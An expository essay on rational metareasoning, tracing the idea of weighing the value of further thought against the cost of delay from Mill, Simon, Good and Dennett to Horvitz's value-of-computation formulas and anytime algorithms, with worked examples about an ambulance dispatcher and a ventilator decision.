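# Rational metareasoning: deciding how deeply to evaluate the consequences of an action

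## What it means to decide how far to look ahead

Rational metareasoning is a method for deciding how much to think before acting. It applies to any agent, human or machine, that chooses among actions by comparing their likely consequences. This comparison takes time, and delay usually has a downside, such as a patient getting worse or a chess clock running down. An agent using this method keeps thinking only while it expects the improvement in its choice to outweigh the downside of the delay.

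Metareasoning means reasoning about which reasoning to do next and when to stop. At the object level, an agent reasons about actions in the world, such as which ambulance to send. At the metalevel, it reasons about that reasoning, such as whether to check the map again. Rational metareasoning comes from artificial intelligence research of the 1980s and early 1990s, and cognitive scientists later used it to explain how people ration their mental effort. Moral philosophers had already met the problem of when to stop deliberating as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. An AI system that judged its actions by their consequences, including moral ones, would also need some point at which to stop. Ideally, that point would have a better basis than a programmer's arbitrary choice, but whether rational metareasoning can provide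 one is an open question.

### The tree of consequences

Planning by consequences amounts to exploring a tree. The root is the present situation. Each branch from the root is an action the agent could take now, and it leads to a new situation with its own branches for whatever could happen next. Search depth is the number of steps of action and consequence the agent examines before estimating an outcome's value.

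Chess shows how fast such a tree grows. White has 20 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 possible games after one move apiece. After two moves apiece there are 197,281, and after five about 69 trillion. A tree with *b* options at each of *d* steps has *b* to the power *d* paths, so the work grows exponentially with the number of steps. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves on average, so a computer 1,225 times faster (35 times 35) can search only one more move by each side in the same time.

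Outside chess, chance also adds branches. An agent with three possible actions, each with three possible results, faces nine branches per step and more than half a million paths after six steps.

To compare branches, the agent needs a common measure. This measure is utility, a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The classical rule of rational choice, as Agrawal and Danks give it in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, is to take the available action with the highest expected utility. In a tree, the agent applies this rule backwards from the far ends. It averages over the results where chance decides, and takes the best option where it will have a choice of its own. The value of the first step therefore depends on everything that follows it.

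No real agent can work out every consequence of an action before choosing it. Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing an action requires computation and computation takes time, so no agent can act perfectly at every instant except in a trivial environment. A program can be built to eventually reach the answer that would have been right when it started. Their example is a chess program that finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. Ordinary acts have a further difficulty that chess moves don't, because their effects have no definite end. This is why utilitarians seem to have to calculate "all consequences of each act for every person for all time," an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses.

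Every actual evaluation stops somewhere and uses an estimate in place of the rest of the tree. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed a formula for this estimate in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the paper that founded computer chess. The formula, which programmers now call an evaluation function, scores the position at which the search stops. Programs need one because a search usually cannot reach the end of the game, as Hsu (2025) explains in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*. The estimate can be badly wrong, depending on the stopping point. If the search stops halfway through an exchange of queens, the player who captured first appears far ahead, but loses that advantage one half-move later.

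### Depth, options and time

An agent that cannot search the whole tree must limit the depth of the search, the number of options it considers at each step, or the time it spends. Shannon's paper describes two kinds of chess program: a "Type A" program examines every legal move down to a set depth, while a "Type B" program drops most moves early and follows the promising ones further. An agent that can examine 100,000 paths can consider ten options at each step to a depth of five, three options to a depth of ten (59,049 paths), or 316 options to a depth of two.

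Limits on the depth, breadth and time of a search carry different risks. A search that is too shallow misses late consequences. For example, someone who sends the last free ambulance across town may not have thought about the next call. A search that is too narrow can miss the best action, however carefully the agent studies the others. Both mistakes are still possible under a time limit, and a poorly organized agent can spend all its time on one branch.

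Metareasoning counts time against further thinking, because searching seven steps deep instead of five harms the agent only through the time (or electricity) that the two extra steps use. The cost of time is what the agent loses by acting later, measured on the same scale as the value of outcomes. Once the agent knows this loss, it can judge whether any further thinking, deeper or broader, is worth the delay.

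### The dispatcher

Suppose an ambulance dispatcher has one emergency call and can send either of two crews. She values sending the nearest crew (option A) at 10 on some scale of benefit to the patient. Sending a better-equipped crew from further away (option B) is worth 14 if its route avoids the day's road closures and 2 if it does not. She has not yet checked which is the case and thinks the two equally likely, so she values B at the average, 8. She could find out by comparing the route with the list of closures, both of which are on her screens.

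If she acts now she sends A and gets 10. If she looks first, then half the time she finds that B is worth 14 and switches, and the other half she finds that B is worth 2 and sends A as she would have done anyway. Before costs, the look is worth

0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 − 10 = 2.

So she should look only if the patient loses less than 2 from the delay. If the loss is 0.5 per minute, the comparison has to take less than four minutes.

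Now suppose that the closer look could only move B to 7 or 9. Both figures are below 10, so she would send A either way. The look is worth nothing because she would know more about B, but no patient would be better off. More generally, if a look is equally likely to move B up or down from 8 by *s*, its value is zero for *s* up to 2 and half of (*s* − 2) above that.

A close call is not in itself a reason to keep thinking, though people tend to agonize over one. If A and B were both estimated at 10 and a look could shift B's estimate by only 0.1 either way, the look would be worth 0.05. Examining the option already in the lead can also be worthwhile. If A were equally likely to be worth 16 or 4, and B were certain to be worth 8, a look at A would again be worth 2, because half the time it would keep her from sending the wrong crew.

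### The general formula

The value of a computation, in words, is

the expected value of the best action after the computation, minus the value of the best action now, minus the cost of time.

De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it in symbols, following the work of Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald:

VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[ max<sub>*a′*</sub> E[U(*a′*) | *b′*] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E[U(*a*) | *b*] ] − cost(*c*)

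VOC stands for value of computation, *c* is the computation, *b* is what the agent believes now, and *b′* is what it will believe after the computation. E is an expected value, U(*a*) is the utility of action *a*, and "max" gives the value for the best action. The outer E averages over the possible results of the computation. For the dispatcher, the best action is worth 10 now and either 14 or 10 after the computation, for an average of 12. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and the stopping rule is to stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

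The whole gain from looking comes from the dispatcher choosing after she has seen the result. On average, her estimate of B stays at 8, since half of 14 plus half of 2 is 8. For the same reason, the value of looking before costs can never be negative, as Agrawal and Danks note, because an agent can examine a risky option without committing to it.

To use the formula, the dispatcher must already have some idea of what looking might reveal and how likely each result is, perhaps from past shifts. She must also measure what is lost by waiting on the same scale as the benefit to the patient. The formula values each computation as if she had to act straight after it, a simplification known as the single-step assumption. The aim is still to maximize expected utility, but this now includes what is lost by deliberating. The statistician I. J. Good called this Type II rationality.

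### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Someone who cares only about consequences can sometimes decline to work them out without contradicting themselves. This is because an account of what makes an act right (a criterion of rightness) is different from a way of deciding what to do (a decision procedure).

In *Act-utilitarianism* (1971), the philosopher R. Eugene Bales distinguished what makes an act right from how to find the right act. He was answering critics who thought that utilitarianism defeats itself in practice. Calculating is itself an act with consequences, so in one of their cases, a bystander who stops to weigh whether to rescue a drowning man has, in effect, chosen to leave him. Bales accepted that such difficulties are real but denied that they affect the theory's account of rightness. The right act could always be the one with the best consequences, even if estimating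 and comparing consequences is a hopeless way to find it.

The same gap exists outside ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of golf, where physics governs the flight of the ball but no player calculates forces before a shot. It also gives the example of investment, where total return determines whether a stock was a good purchase, but the best method for most people may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. The criterion is still needed to choose among methods.

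Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and Morality*, named the two positions. Subjective consequentialists hold that people should try to work out the best act whenever they face a choice. Objective consequentialists hold only that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, and leave open how to choose it. An objective consequentialist has good reason to train herself to act fast in an obvious emergency. For other decisions, Railton recommends standing dispositions to spend more or less time depending on how important the matter seems, how much information there is and how predictable the choice is. This is close to the formula. If the dispatcher can already predict that she will send A whatever she finds, further thought is worth nothing. If she is deciding which shoelace to tie first, the gain from thinking is too small to justify even a second's delay.

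The dispatcher can decide well and still choose the wrong act. Suppose the delay from looking first would reduce the value of the outcome by 3, so she sends A at once, but B's route was in fact clear. Judged by actual results, she should have sent B immediately. Her method was still the best she had, because looking first had an expected value of 12 − 3 = 9, compared with 10 for sending A at once.

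In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), the moral philosopher R. M. Hare split moral thinking into two levels. Critical thinking works out what would be best for everyone in the particular case, while intuitive thinking relies on simple principles learned in advance, for use when there is no time. Hare imagined an archangel who could do all the critical thinking in a moment, and a "prole" who could do none. Humans are a mixture of both, and Hare said there is "no philosophical answer to the question" of when they should think like one or the other, because it depends on each person's powers of thought and character. The value of computation is a possible answer, or at least a way of saying what the answer depends on.

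Hare's second reason for relying on trained intuitions was that people under stress "cook" their critical thinking to suit themselves. Someone who wants to tell a lie will easily conclude, after some reflection, that the lie does more good than harm. This reason fits the formula less well, because the proof that more thinking can do no harm, leaving aside the time and effort it takes, assumes an agent who reads the result honestly. When people use extra thinking mostly to find excuses, its true value can be negative even before counting that time and effort.

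### What "non-arbitrary" means

A stopping point is non-arbitrary when it follows from the agent's aims and situation rather than being set by hand. One test is to ask why the agent stopped there and not one step later. If a chess program always searches six half-moves deep, or a dispatcher always thinks for thirty seconds, the only answer may be that someone picked the number. Herbert Simon's well-known alternative is to search until an option is good enough, but this leaves the same question open wherever the agent works to a preset "aspiration level," as Russell and Subramanian describe it. The dispatcher who follows the formula can answer that she stopped because another look would have gained 2 while the delay would have lost 3. If the patient had been stable and the delay would have lost only 1, she would have gone on.

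A fixed limit can also pass this test if it follows from the agent's aims and the facts. For example, an ambulance service might study its past calls and find that thirty seconds of thought gave the best results on average. A thirty-second rule would then pass, even though it looks arbitrary.

A stopping point can be non-arbitrary and still be wrong. A dispatcher who misjudges the odds of a clear route will stop thinking at the wrong moment, but for good reasons. Using the formula also doesn't guarantee a non-arbitrary stopping point, because the result depends on the numbers put into it. If someone sets the penalty for a minute's delay at a figure that seems about right, they also indirectly choose when the thinking stops.

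## 1861–1986: Mill, Simon, Good and Dennett on limited time for calculation

Victorian critics of utilitarianism often objected that nobody has time, before acting, to work out how an action will affect the general happiness. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill (1861), in *What Utilitarianism Is*, a chapter of his book *Utilitarianism*, replied that one might as well call Christianity impossible because there is no time to read the whole Bible before each act. He argued that people have had all of human history to learn what effects actions tend to have, so a man tempted to steal does not have to start working out whether theft makes people unhappy.

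Mill's best-known comparison is with sailors, who navigate using the Nautical Almanac, a yearly book of tables giving the positions of the sun, moon, planets and main stars. Astronomers do the long calculations on land, well before the voyage. Mill wrote that nobody denies that navigation rests on astronomy just "because sailors cannot wait to calculate the Nautical Almanack." In the same way, people go through life with their minds made up on most questions of right and wrong, thanks to rules that earlier generations drew from experience.

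On this reply, people do the calculation before anyone needs the answer, and they can use the result in many decisions. A ten-year study would never be worth doing for one decision, but it can be if millions of people use the result.

Mill also thought that people need to appeal directly to the general happiness only when two of the ordinary rules conflict, for example when keeping a promise would put someone in danger. Even then, most good actions concern only a few people, and the agent need not think beyond them except to avoid violating anyone else's rights. Mill did not say how long to deliberate when rules conflict. He also thought that the rules could always be improved, which leaves open when to re-examine a rule rather than rely on it.

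### Simon's house seller

Economists had their own all-calculating agent, "economic man", who knew his options, could rank every outcome and could compute which option was best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon wanted to replace him with an agent that has only the information and computing power that real people have. This agent sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets the level. Simon later named this method satisficing.

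Stopping at the first good enough option can greatly reduce the search. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate, for example, doesn't look for another. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side from the middle of a game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. When he looked only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he had to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of two test positions.

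Most decisions have no outcome like checkmate that clearly counts as success, so the agent needs another way to set its aspiration level. Simon's example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. To the objection that the seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, Simon answered that offers often arrive one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before he sees the next. In an appendix, Simon showed that the seller's acceptance price each day should equal what he can expect to get if he does not sell that day and chooses as well as possible afterwards.

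Suppose he has three days, and each day brings one offer that is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day he must take whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average. On the second day he should therefore refuse anything lower than $15,000, and at the start of that day he can expect

(18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000) / 3 = $16,000.

So on the first day he should refuse $15,000 and hold out for $18,000. If each day's wait costs him $1,500, the same reasoning gives an acceptance price of $13,500 on the second day and $14,000 on the first, so he should accept a first-day offer of $15,000.

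This aspiration level follows from the likely offers and the cost of waiting. But Simon pointed out that to calculate it, the seller needs almost complete information about the probabilities of all later offers. A seller without that information will start high, with no reason for the exact price, then watch the offers and adjust the price until one meets it. More generally, Simon suggested, aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. This tends to bring the search to an end, but when it ends depends on the starting price and how quickly the seller lowers it. A seller who starts at $25,000 and drops by $500 a week may wait months longer than one who starts at $17,000.

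Simon defended this mainly by arguing that people generally don't know what further search will cost them, and often have no common scale for what they want (he mentions comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige). Satisficing suits such people because it doesn't require them to estimate the cost of more information. The drawback is that without such an estimate, they cannot tell whether further search would have been worthwhile. In a 1976 remark that Russell and Subramanian quote, Simon described the full problem as finding the best decision "net of computational costs."

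### Putting a price on information and on thought

Ronald Howard, an engineer who helped found decision analysis, showed how to calculate how much further information is worth in *Information Value Theory* (1966). His example is a company bidding for a contract, which it will win if it bids less than its lowest competitor. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (say, in millions of dollars), and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Without further information, the best bid is 1.25, and the expected profit is 9/32, or about 0.28.

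If the company could learn its own cost before bidding, its expected profit would rise by only 1/96. Learning the rival bid instead would double its expected profit, a gain of 27/96, because the company could bid just below its rival or stay out when the rival had bid too low. The rival bid is therefore worth 27 times as much to learn as the cost. Learning both would be worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 obtained by adding the separate values. An agent that values one piece of information at a time, as the single-step assumption requires, can therefore undervalue gathering several.

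Unlike Howard's company, which buys facts it does not have, a chess player can already see the whole position. Thinking still helps because the player has not worked out what follows from it. I. J. Good had already dealt with this kind of ignorance in *Rational Decisions* (1952), which began as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. In it, he weighed the time spent on calculation against its expected benefit. In 1971 he named this Type II rationality, to distinguish it from perfect or Type I rationality, which takes no account of the time and effort of thinking.

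Good also proved, in 1967, that looking can never have a negative value before costs. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, notes that the rule never to turn down free information is sometimes called Good's Principle, and gives the usual answer to apparent exceptions, that they involve a hidden cost of learning.

In 1968 Good drew up a 29-point plan for computer chess. A chess program searches by expanding positions, which means looking one move further from a position and updating the scores. As Russell and Subramanian interpret Good, a program with Type II rationality would run the sequence of expansions that leads to the best move, out of all the sequences it could finish within the time limit. It would usually play the same move as a perfect player, though in a sense by accident, because more searching might have led it to choose a different move. Finding the ideal sequence can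 itself take an enormous amount of computation. Good proposed a much simpler rule for controlling the search, which Russell and Subramanian call nearly practical but far from optimal.

Any such rule needs a score for each position where the search stops. Chess programmers had been writing formulas for those scores since Shannon, but utilitarians had nothing similar for the consequences of ordinary actions.

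### Dennett's objection

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1986), in *The Moral First Aid Manual*, a Tanner Lecture at the University of Michigan, returned to Mill's almanac and argued that utilitarians had never produced one. He thought ethics was more like weather forecasting than astronomy. North American forecasters at the time divided the atmosphere into about 100,000 cells, each some thirty miles across and ten thousand feet high, with about a dozen measurements or fewer per cell. They understood fairly well how neighbouring cells affect one another, but the calculation strained the largest supercomputers, and a twenty-four-hour forecast is useless if it takes thirty-six hours to compute.

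Dennett then imagined a weather bureau with a perfect method that needs a month of computing to predict tomorrow's weather. The staff tell a visitor that they don't use it for the daily forecast. Instead, they look at the maps, apply their favourite sayings ("red sky at night, sailor's delight") and vote, and their record is pretty good.

Moral rules of thumb are in a worse position, according to Dennett, because meteorologists at least agree on the underlying theory and moral philosophers do not. Nor has anyone derived the everyday rules from utilitarianism, even slowly and in advance. People have only guessed that the rules are consistent with the theory. In a footnote, Dennett allowed one arguable exception, the political scientist Robert Axelrod's derivation of the rule Tit for Tat, which is to cooperate at first and then copy the other party's last move. But the proof assumes that the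 parties give enough weight to their future dealings, and people can disagree endlessly about whether they do.

The other half of the objection is that a planner may not know how to score the consequences it predicts, and a faster computer would not remove this problem. In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Dennett asked what score a planner should have given this outcome if it had been one of the possible consequences of a plan, with some probability attached. He leaves the reader to supply the reasons for scoring it one way or the other. The accident was frightening and expensive, but it also led to stricter safety rules, and it made nuclear power less popular, which could be good or bad depending on what replaced it. In 1986 Dennett thought that nobody could yet say whether the accident had been good or bad, and that no particular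 length of time was sure to settle it. He concluded that the morally relevant effects of actions are "bound to be incalculable unless we place arbitrary limits on them."

Chess programs face a milder form of this problem when a search stops halfway through an exchange of queens. But checkmate is a definite result, from which a player can reason backwards to the value of earlier positions. Programmers can also have the search continue through a series of captures and score the board only once the position is quiet. Dennett saw no equally trustworthy principle for real life. Three Mile Island had been quiet for years after the accident, yet nobody could say whether the accident's consequences were good or bad overall.

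A chess program rarely searches all the way to checkmate either, so it relies on estimates, as a planner would. Programmers can test these estimates because games end. If positions that the program scores as winning keep turning into losses, the scoring formula is wrong. A planner who scores a reactor accident at −50 will never see a final result to compare it with. An ambulance service can at least count how many patients survive, but if it judges dispatchers by survival, it has chosen to leave out later effects.

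The difficulty also applies to estimating the value of further thinking. The dispatcher could calculate the value of checking the road closures because she knew that it would change her estimate of option B to either 14 or 2. A planner who has no idea how far or in which direction another hour's thought might move the score of a meltdown cannot make the same calculation.

Dennett compared consequentialism, as many sceptics see it, to the stock-market advice to buy low and sell high, which is sound but useless in practice. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson objected that neither piece of advice is strictly empty, since someone who wanted to lose money should ignore the stock-market advice. Dennett agreed, but investors still can't use that advice to choose shares. He cited Onora O'Neill's example of two utilitarians, Garrett Hardin and Peter Singer, who used the same information about famine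 and reached opposite conclusions. Singer wanted drastic action to feed the hungry, while Hardin wanted to prevent such aid because he thought it was short-sighted.

Dennett thinks followers of Immanuel Kant handle this problem no better. They test the principle behind an action by asking whether everyone could act on it, but an action fits endlessly many principles, and they have no quick way to decide which to test.

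### A quarter of a million dossiers

Dennett gave up on an almanac and asked what a manual of moral first aid would contain. He began with a philosophy department that has agreed to award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 valid applications, each with a long dossier, and every applicant has a right to equal consideration. At ten minutes per dossier, one person would need about twenty years of full-time work to read them all. Dennett supposed that a proper evaluation would stop the department from teaching and use up the whole award fund, so nobody would gain.

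When he put the case to colleagues, they usually suggested a procedure like this. The department first screens the candidates by a few crude signs of quality that are easy to check, such as grades, the number of philosophy courses taken or even the weight of the dossier. A lottery then reduces the rest to 50 or 100 finalists, whose files a committee reads carefully before voting. The winner will almost certainly not be the best candidate, and some of the losers could probably prove in court that they were better. But the department may not have been able to make a better decision in the time it had.

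The department already has all the information, so its problem, as in Good's chess, is the time it takes to think, not the time it takes to find things out. Dennett identified the procedure as Simon's satisficing and found the same pattern at every level. At the meeting to design the competition, members have more suggestions than they can discuss in two hours, so the chairman ignores some who may have good ideas, lets the others argue for a while, picks out a few points and calls a vote. Afterwards some people think the department could have handled 200 finalists, or made do with 20. A member who wonders whether to protest goes through a similarly rushed process in her head before she lets the matter drop.

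A department could, however, calculate how many finalists to choose if it could put a value on a better winner. If the lottery is fair and the committee can always recognize the best finalist, the winner of a group of *n* will on average rank above a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of those who survived the first cut. That is about 95% for 20 finalists, 98% for 50, 99% for 100 and 99.5% for 200. Each extra dossier therefore adds less than the last one but takes as long to read. The department would need other ways to decide how much a better winner is worth and whether grades were a sensible first cut.

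Dennett himself had doubts about calling any such procedure optimal, because the claim tends to weaken under questioning. "This is the best possible design" becomes "this is the best we could do, given our limitations," and someone can then ask why those limitations count as fixed. The department could have hired more readers or changed its teaching. To decide which limits to accept, it has to treat others as fixed, and Dennett denied that there is a single best standpoint for deciding this. He nevertheless considered his manual as pure an ideal as any other in ethics. It is the book an ideally rational agent would write for its own use if it fully understood its limitations. Russell and Subramanian later cited the lecture as broadly consistent with bounded optimality, their proposal to look for the best program for a limited machine.

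### Conversation-stoppers

A department that has to decide quickly needs colleagues who raise the right considerations early, and it needs remarks that end the discussion, which Dennett called "conversation-stoppers." A magic word would not work on intelligent people, because they would ask why they should obey it. A good conversation-stopper has to appeal to their reason while discouraging them from reasoning further. His examples include "But that would do more harm than good," "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise."

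Dennett thought none of these remarks could survive unlimited questioning. Any policy that protects them from questioning can also be questioned, so a process that demands a justification for everything never ends unless something stops it without a further reason. But he did not want any stopper to be permanently beyond criticism. He expected no single stable solution, only temporary balances between endless questioning and stoppers that no one may question. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had dismissed natural rights as "nonsense upon stilts." Dennett replied that talk of rights may be good nonsense, because the stilts usually keep it high enough above the argument to end it.

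Accepting a rule is not enough either, since a clever agent can always reopen the question. Dennett illustrated the danger with a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems obviously right until a player wonders whether the other nineteen will refrain. If each of them independently refrains with probability *q*, refraining is worth $1,000 × *q*<sup>19</sup> on average. That is about $377 when *q* is 95%, and less than the $100 from pushing when *q* is below about 89%. Each player can also see that the others may be doing this calculation, which lowers everyone's confidence further. A group of slow thinkers might therefore earn more than a group of logicians.

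The puzzle does not refute Good's proof that free information cannot hurt, because the proof is about one agent choosing alone. It does show that a group can lose by deliberating even when thinking takes no time. Dennett took such cases as a reason to want some unquestioning commitment to rules, one that further argument does not easily dislodge.

People also have to limit what they start deliberating about. Most moral theories can explain what to do when a drowning man calls for help. Dennett said the harder problem is that people hear a thousand cries for help every day, with plenty of information about how to respond, and cannot weigh them all. They rely on default habits that keep their attention on their own projects and are only occasionally interrupted. He called these defaults "indefensible," in quotation marks, because nobody could justify each of them, yet people could hardly act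 without them.

Piper (2018), in *For and Against Moral Conversation-Stoppers*, agrees with Dennett that stoppers help in practice, but argues that being habitually suspicious of them has moral and philosophical benefits. Such suspicion is reasonable because a phrase can end a discussion without being right, and "that would be unnatural" has ended many that should have continued. But suspicion also takes time, and someone who questions every stopper loses the benefit of having them. It is easiest to question them between decisions, when nobody is waiting for an answer.

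## 1987–2001: Horvitz, anytime algorithms and acting on unfinished reasoning

A year after Dennett's lecture, *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) proposed that a computer could judge for itself whether further calculation was worth the wait. Eric Horvitz, then a doctoral student at Stanford University, wrote it for researchers who wanted to build medical programs on probability and utility theory. Such a program needs the probability of each possible condition given the patient's symptoms. The time needed to calculate these probabilities exactly can grow exponentially with the size of the program's web of connected medical facts, so the answer may arrive too late to help the patient.

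Most researchers who faced this problem looked for fairly simple methods in the spirit of Simon's satisficing. Horvitz objected that these methods could do much worse than a better analysis, especially when the stakes are high. He wanted to keep utility theory and use it to decide how much calculation to do.

Horvitz assessed the total value of a computation by weighing the value of its result against the disadvantages of the inference that produced it. The main disadvantage is usually delay, but he also counted a doctor's inability to understand the program's reasoning, so a slower method that explained its advice could be the better choice.

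Horvitz pointed out that many unfinished answers are useful, such as a partly sorted file, though computer scientists had mostly studied how long an algorithm takes to finish. He looked for methods whose results improve steadily with time and eventually reach the best answer, though they usually take longer to finish than methods that produce nothing until the end. For the most urgent cases, he suggested that a program use its idle time to prepare advice in advance, starting with the most likely, important or time-critical problems. This resembles Mill's almanac, but adds a way to decide what to calculate first. The same paper introduced the term "bounded optimality" for making the best use of limited computing resources.

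Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, gave their own formula for the value of computation, which they call the expected value of computation (EVC). When the value of the result and the cost of inference can simply be added together, it is

EVC(*r′*) = [ Σ<sub>*v′*</sub> u<sub>o</sub>(*v′*) p(*v′* | *r′*) − u<sub>o</sub>(*v*) ] − [ u<sub>i</sub>(*r′*) − u<sub>i</sub>(*r*) ]

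Here *r* is the time and memory used so far, and *r′* is the total after some further computing. The present result is *v*, and *v′* is a result that the further computing might produce, with probability p(*v′* | *r′*). The function u<sub>o</sub> gives the value of a result, and u<sub>i</sub> gives the value lost by using time and memory on inference. The first bracket is therefore the expected improvement in the result, and the second is the additional loss. An agent can calculate the EVC of another second, minute or hour of computing. It should stop and act when no amount of further computing has a positive EVC.

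### A patient who may need a ventilator

The medical case in the 1989 paper involves a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may have mild respiratory distress or respiratory failure, and an automated assistant has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and isn't treated at once, she runs a high risk of cardiac arrest. But an unnecessary ventilator is also dangerous, because weaning a patient with severe lung disease off it may take a long time, and a long hospital stay could expose her to a fatal pneumonia.

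There are four possible outcomes, since she may or may not be in failure and may or may not go on the ventilator. Suppose they have the following invented values.

| | In respiratory failure | Not in respiratory failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 70 | 60 |
| No ventilator | 10 | 100 |

If the probability of failure is *p*, the ventilator has an expected value of 70*p* + 60(1 − *p*), and leaving her off it has an expected value of 10*p* + 100(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0.4. Above this threshold the assistant should recommend the ventilator, and below it the assistant should not. In general, the threshold is

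*p*\* = *L* / (*L* + *G*)

where *G* is what a patient in failure gains from the ventilator (here 60) and *L* is what a patient who is not in failure loses from it (here 40).

Horvitz and his co-authors assumed that ventilating a patient in failure helps less the longer it is delayed, until it is no better than leaving her untreated, while a patient who doesn't need the ventilator loses nothing by waiting. So *G* shrinks toward zero as the assistant calculates, and the threshold rises. If *G* falls from 60 to 40, the threshold rises to 0.5.

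### The value of finishing the calculation

The assistant does not yet know *p* exactly because it has not finished calculating the probability of respiratory failure implied by its network of medical facts and a set of symptoms. Horvitz and his co-authors call the number it would eventually reach φ. If the assistant has to act immediately, it should use the average of the values φ might have.

The expected value of perfect computation is what the assistant would gain, on average, if it could learn φ instantly and at no cost:

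EVPC = ∫ p(φ) max<sub>*D*</sub> u(*D*, φ) dφ − max<sub>*D*</sub> u(*D*, φ̄)

*D* is the decision, φ̄ is the average of φ, and u(*D*, φ) is the expected value of the decision when the probability of failure is φ.

Suppose the assistant has established only that φ lies between 0.2 and 0.8, with all values in that range equally likely. The average is 0.5, so if it acts now it should recommend the ventilator, which has an expected value of 65. There is a one in three chance that φ is below 0.4, in which case the recommendation should change. The improvement in those cases ranges from 0 to 20 and averages 10. The expected value of perfect computation is therefore 10/3, or about 3.3. Whatever algorithm it uses, the assistant should not continue if the loss from delay is certain to exceed 3.3.

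Even a perfect calculation would give only the probability that the woman is in respiratory failure, given the symptoms and the network. An instant test that settled the question would be worth much more. It would lead to an outcome worth 70 half the time and 100 the other half, for an average of 85, which is 20 more than acting now. An assistant with access to such a test should generally order it before spending minutes on the calculation.

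### Narrowing the bounds

Horvitz and his colleagues tested these ideas on a network of 37 connected facts about intensive-care patients. They used a method called bounded conditioning, which *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989) describes in more detail. Exact calculation is difficult because the connections form loops. If the program assumes values for a few well-chosen facts, the loops disappear and the rest of the calculation is fast. But the program must then repeat the calculation for every combination of values those facts could have, and weight each answer by how likely the combination is.

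The program starts with the most likely combinations. Those it has not yet examined could add anything from zero to their total weight, so the bounds on the answer are always as wide as that weight. For example, if the examined combinations have a total weight of 0.75 and contribute 0.45 to the probability of respiratory failure, the final answer must lie between 0.45 and 0.70.

A few combinations are usually far more likely than the rest, so most of the narrowing happens early. If every combination had the same weight, the bounds would narrow at a constant rate. In one version of the 37-node test, the program assumed values for five facts, which produced 144 subproblems. Each took about 12 seconds on a 17 MHz processor. The gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds, to about 0.5 after three subproblems and 0.25 after six. Solving all 144 would have taken nearly half an hour. The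 paper on bounded conditioning gives another example from the same network, with 108 subproblems of about 5 seconds each, in which the bounds also narrowed quickly at first.

The program often doesn't need a precise answer. If the threshold for using the ventilator is 0.4 and the bounds on the probability of respiratory failure are 0.55 and 0.80, further computation can't change the decision, even though there is at least a 20% chance that the patient is not in respiratory failure. The program should act at once, like the dispatcher who would send crew A whatever she found.

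When the threshold lies between the bounds, the program has to estimate what more computing would achieve. One version of the method in the 1989 paper treats the future, narrower bounds as equally likely to fall anywhere within the present ones. Suppose the bounds are again 0.2 and 0.8, the gap between them will halve every 36 seconds, and the threshold stays at 0.4. Suppose too that each minute of delay lowers the value of the outcome by 0.9, whatever is wrong with the patient. The program can then compare several amounts of further computing.

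| Further computing | Width of bounds | Expected improvement | Cost of delay | EVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.54 | −0.12 |
| 72 seconds | 0.15 | 1.74 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| 108 seconds | 0.075 | 2.51 | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| 144 seconds | 0.0375 | 2.92 | 2.16 | 0.76 |

A program that evaluated only the next 36 seconds of computing would stop immediately, because bounds that are still wide will rarely move the average below 0.4. But 108 seconds of computing is clearly worthwhile, which is why Horvitz's stopping rule covers every further amount of computing, not just the next step.

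The stopping point also depends on the values of the four outcomes. If a second patient cared more about avoiding an unnecessary ventilator, so that *L* was 60 instead of 40, the threshold would be 0.5 instead of 0.4. With bounds of 0.42 and 0.60, the program should stop for the first patient but might need to continue for the second. Neither stopping point is arbitrary if the values come from the patients and not from a programmer's guess.

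Horvitz and his colleagues used sample sets of utilities, with no patients, and gave the network one piece of evidence at a time. They found that the bounds could cross a decision threshold well before the calculation finished, and that the program could obtain a large fraction of the expected value of perfect computation early on. This is good evidence that a program can save time by stopping early, but not that patients would do better, which would also require the network's probabilities and the utilities to be right. The researchers acknowledged that calculating the EVC can take considerable time, and suggested doing some of this work in advance.

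### Anytime algorithms

Bounded conditioning is an anytime algorithm, a procedure that can be stopped early and still return an answer, usually a better one the longer it runs. Dean and Boddy coined the term at Brown University in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). Horvitz had developed nearly the same idea under the name "flexible computation."

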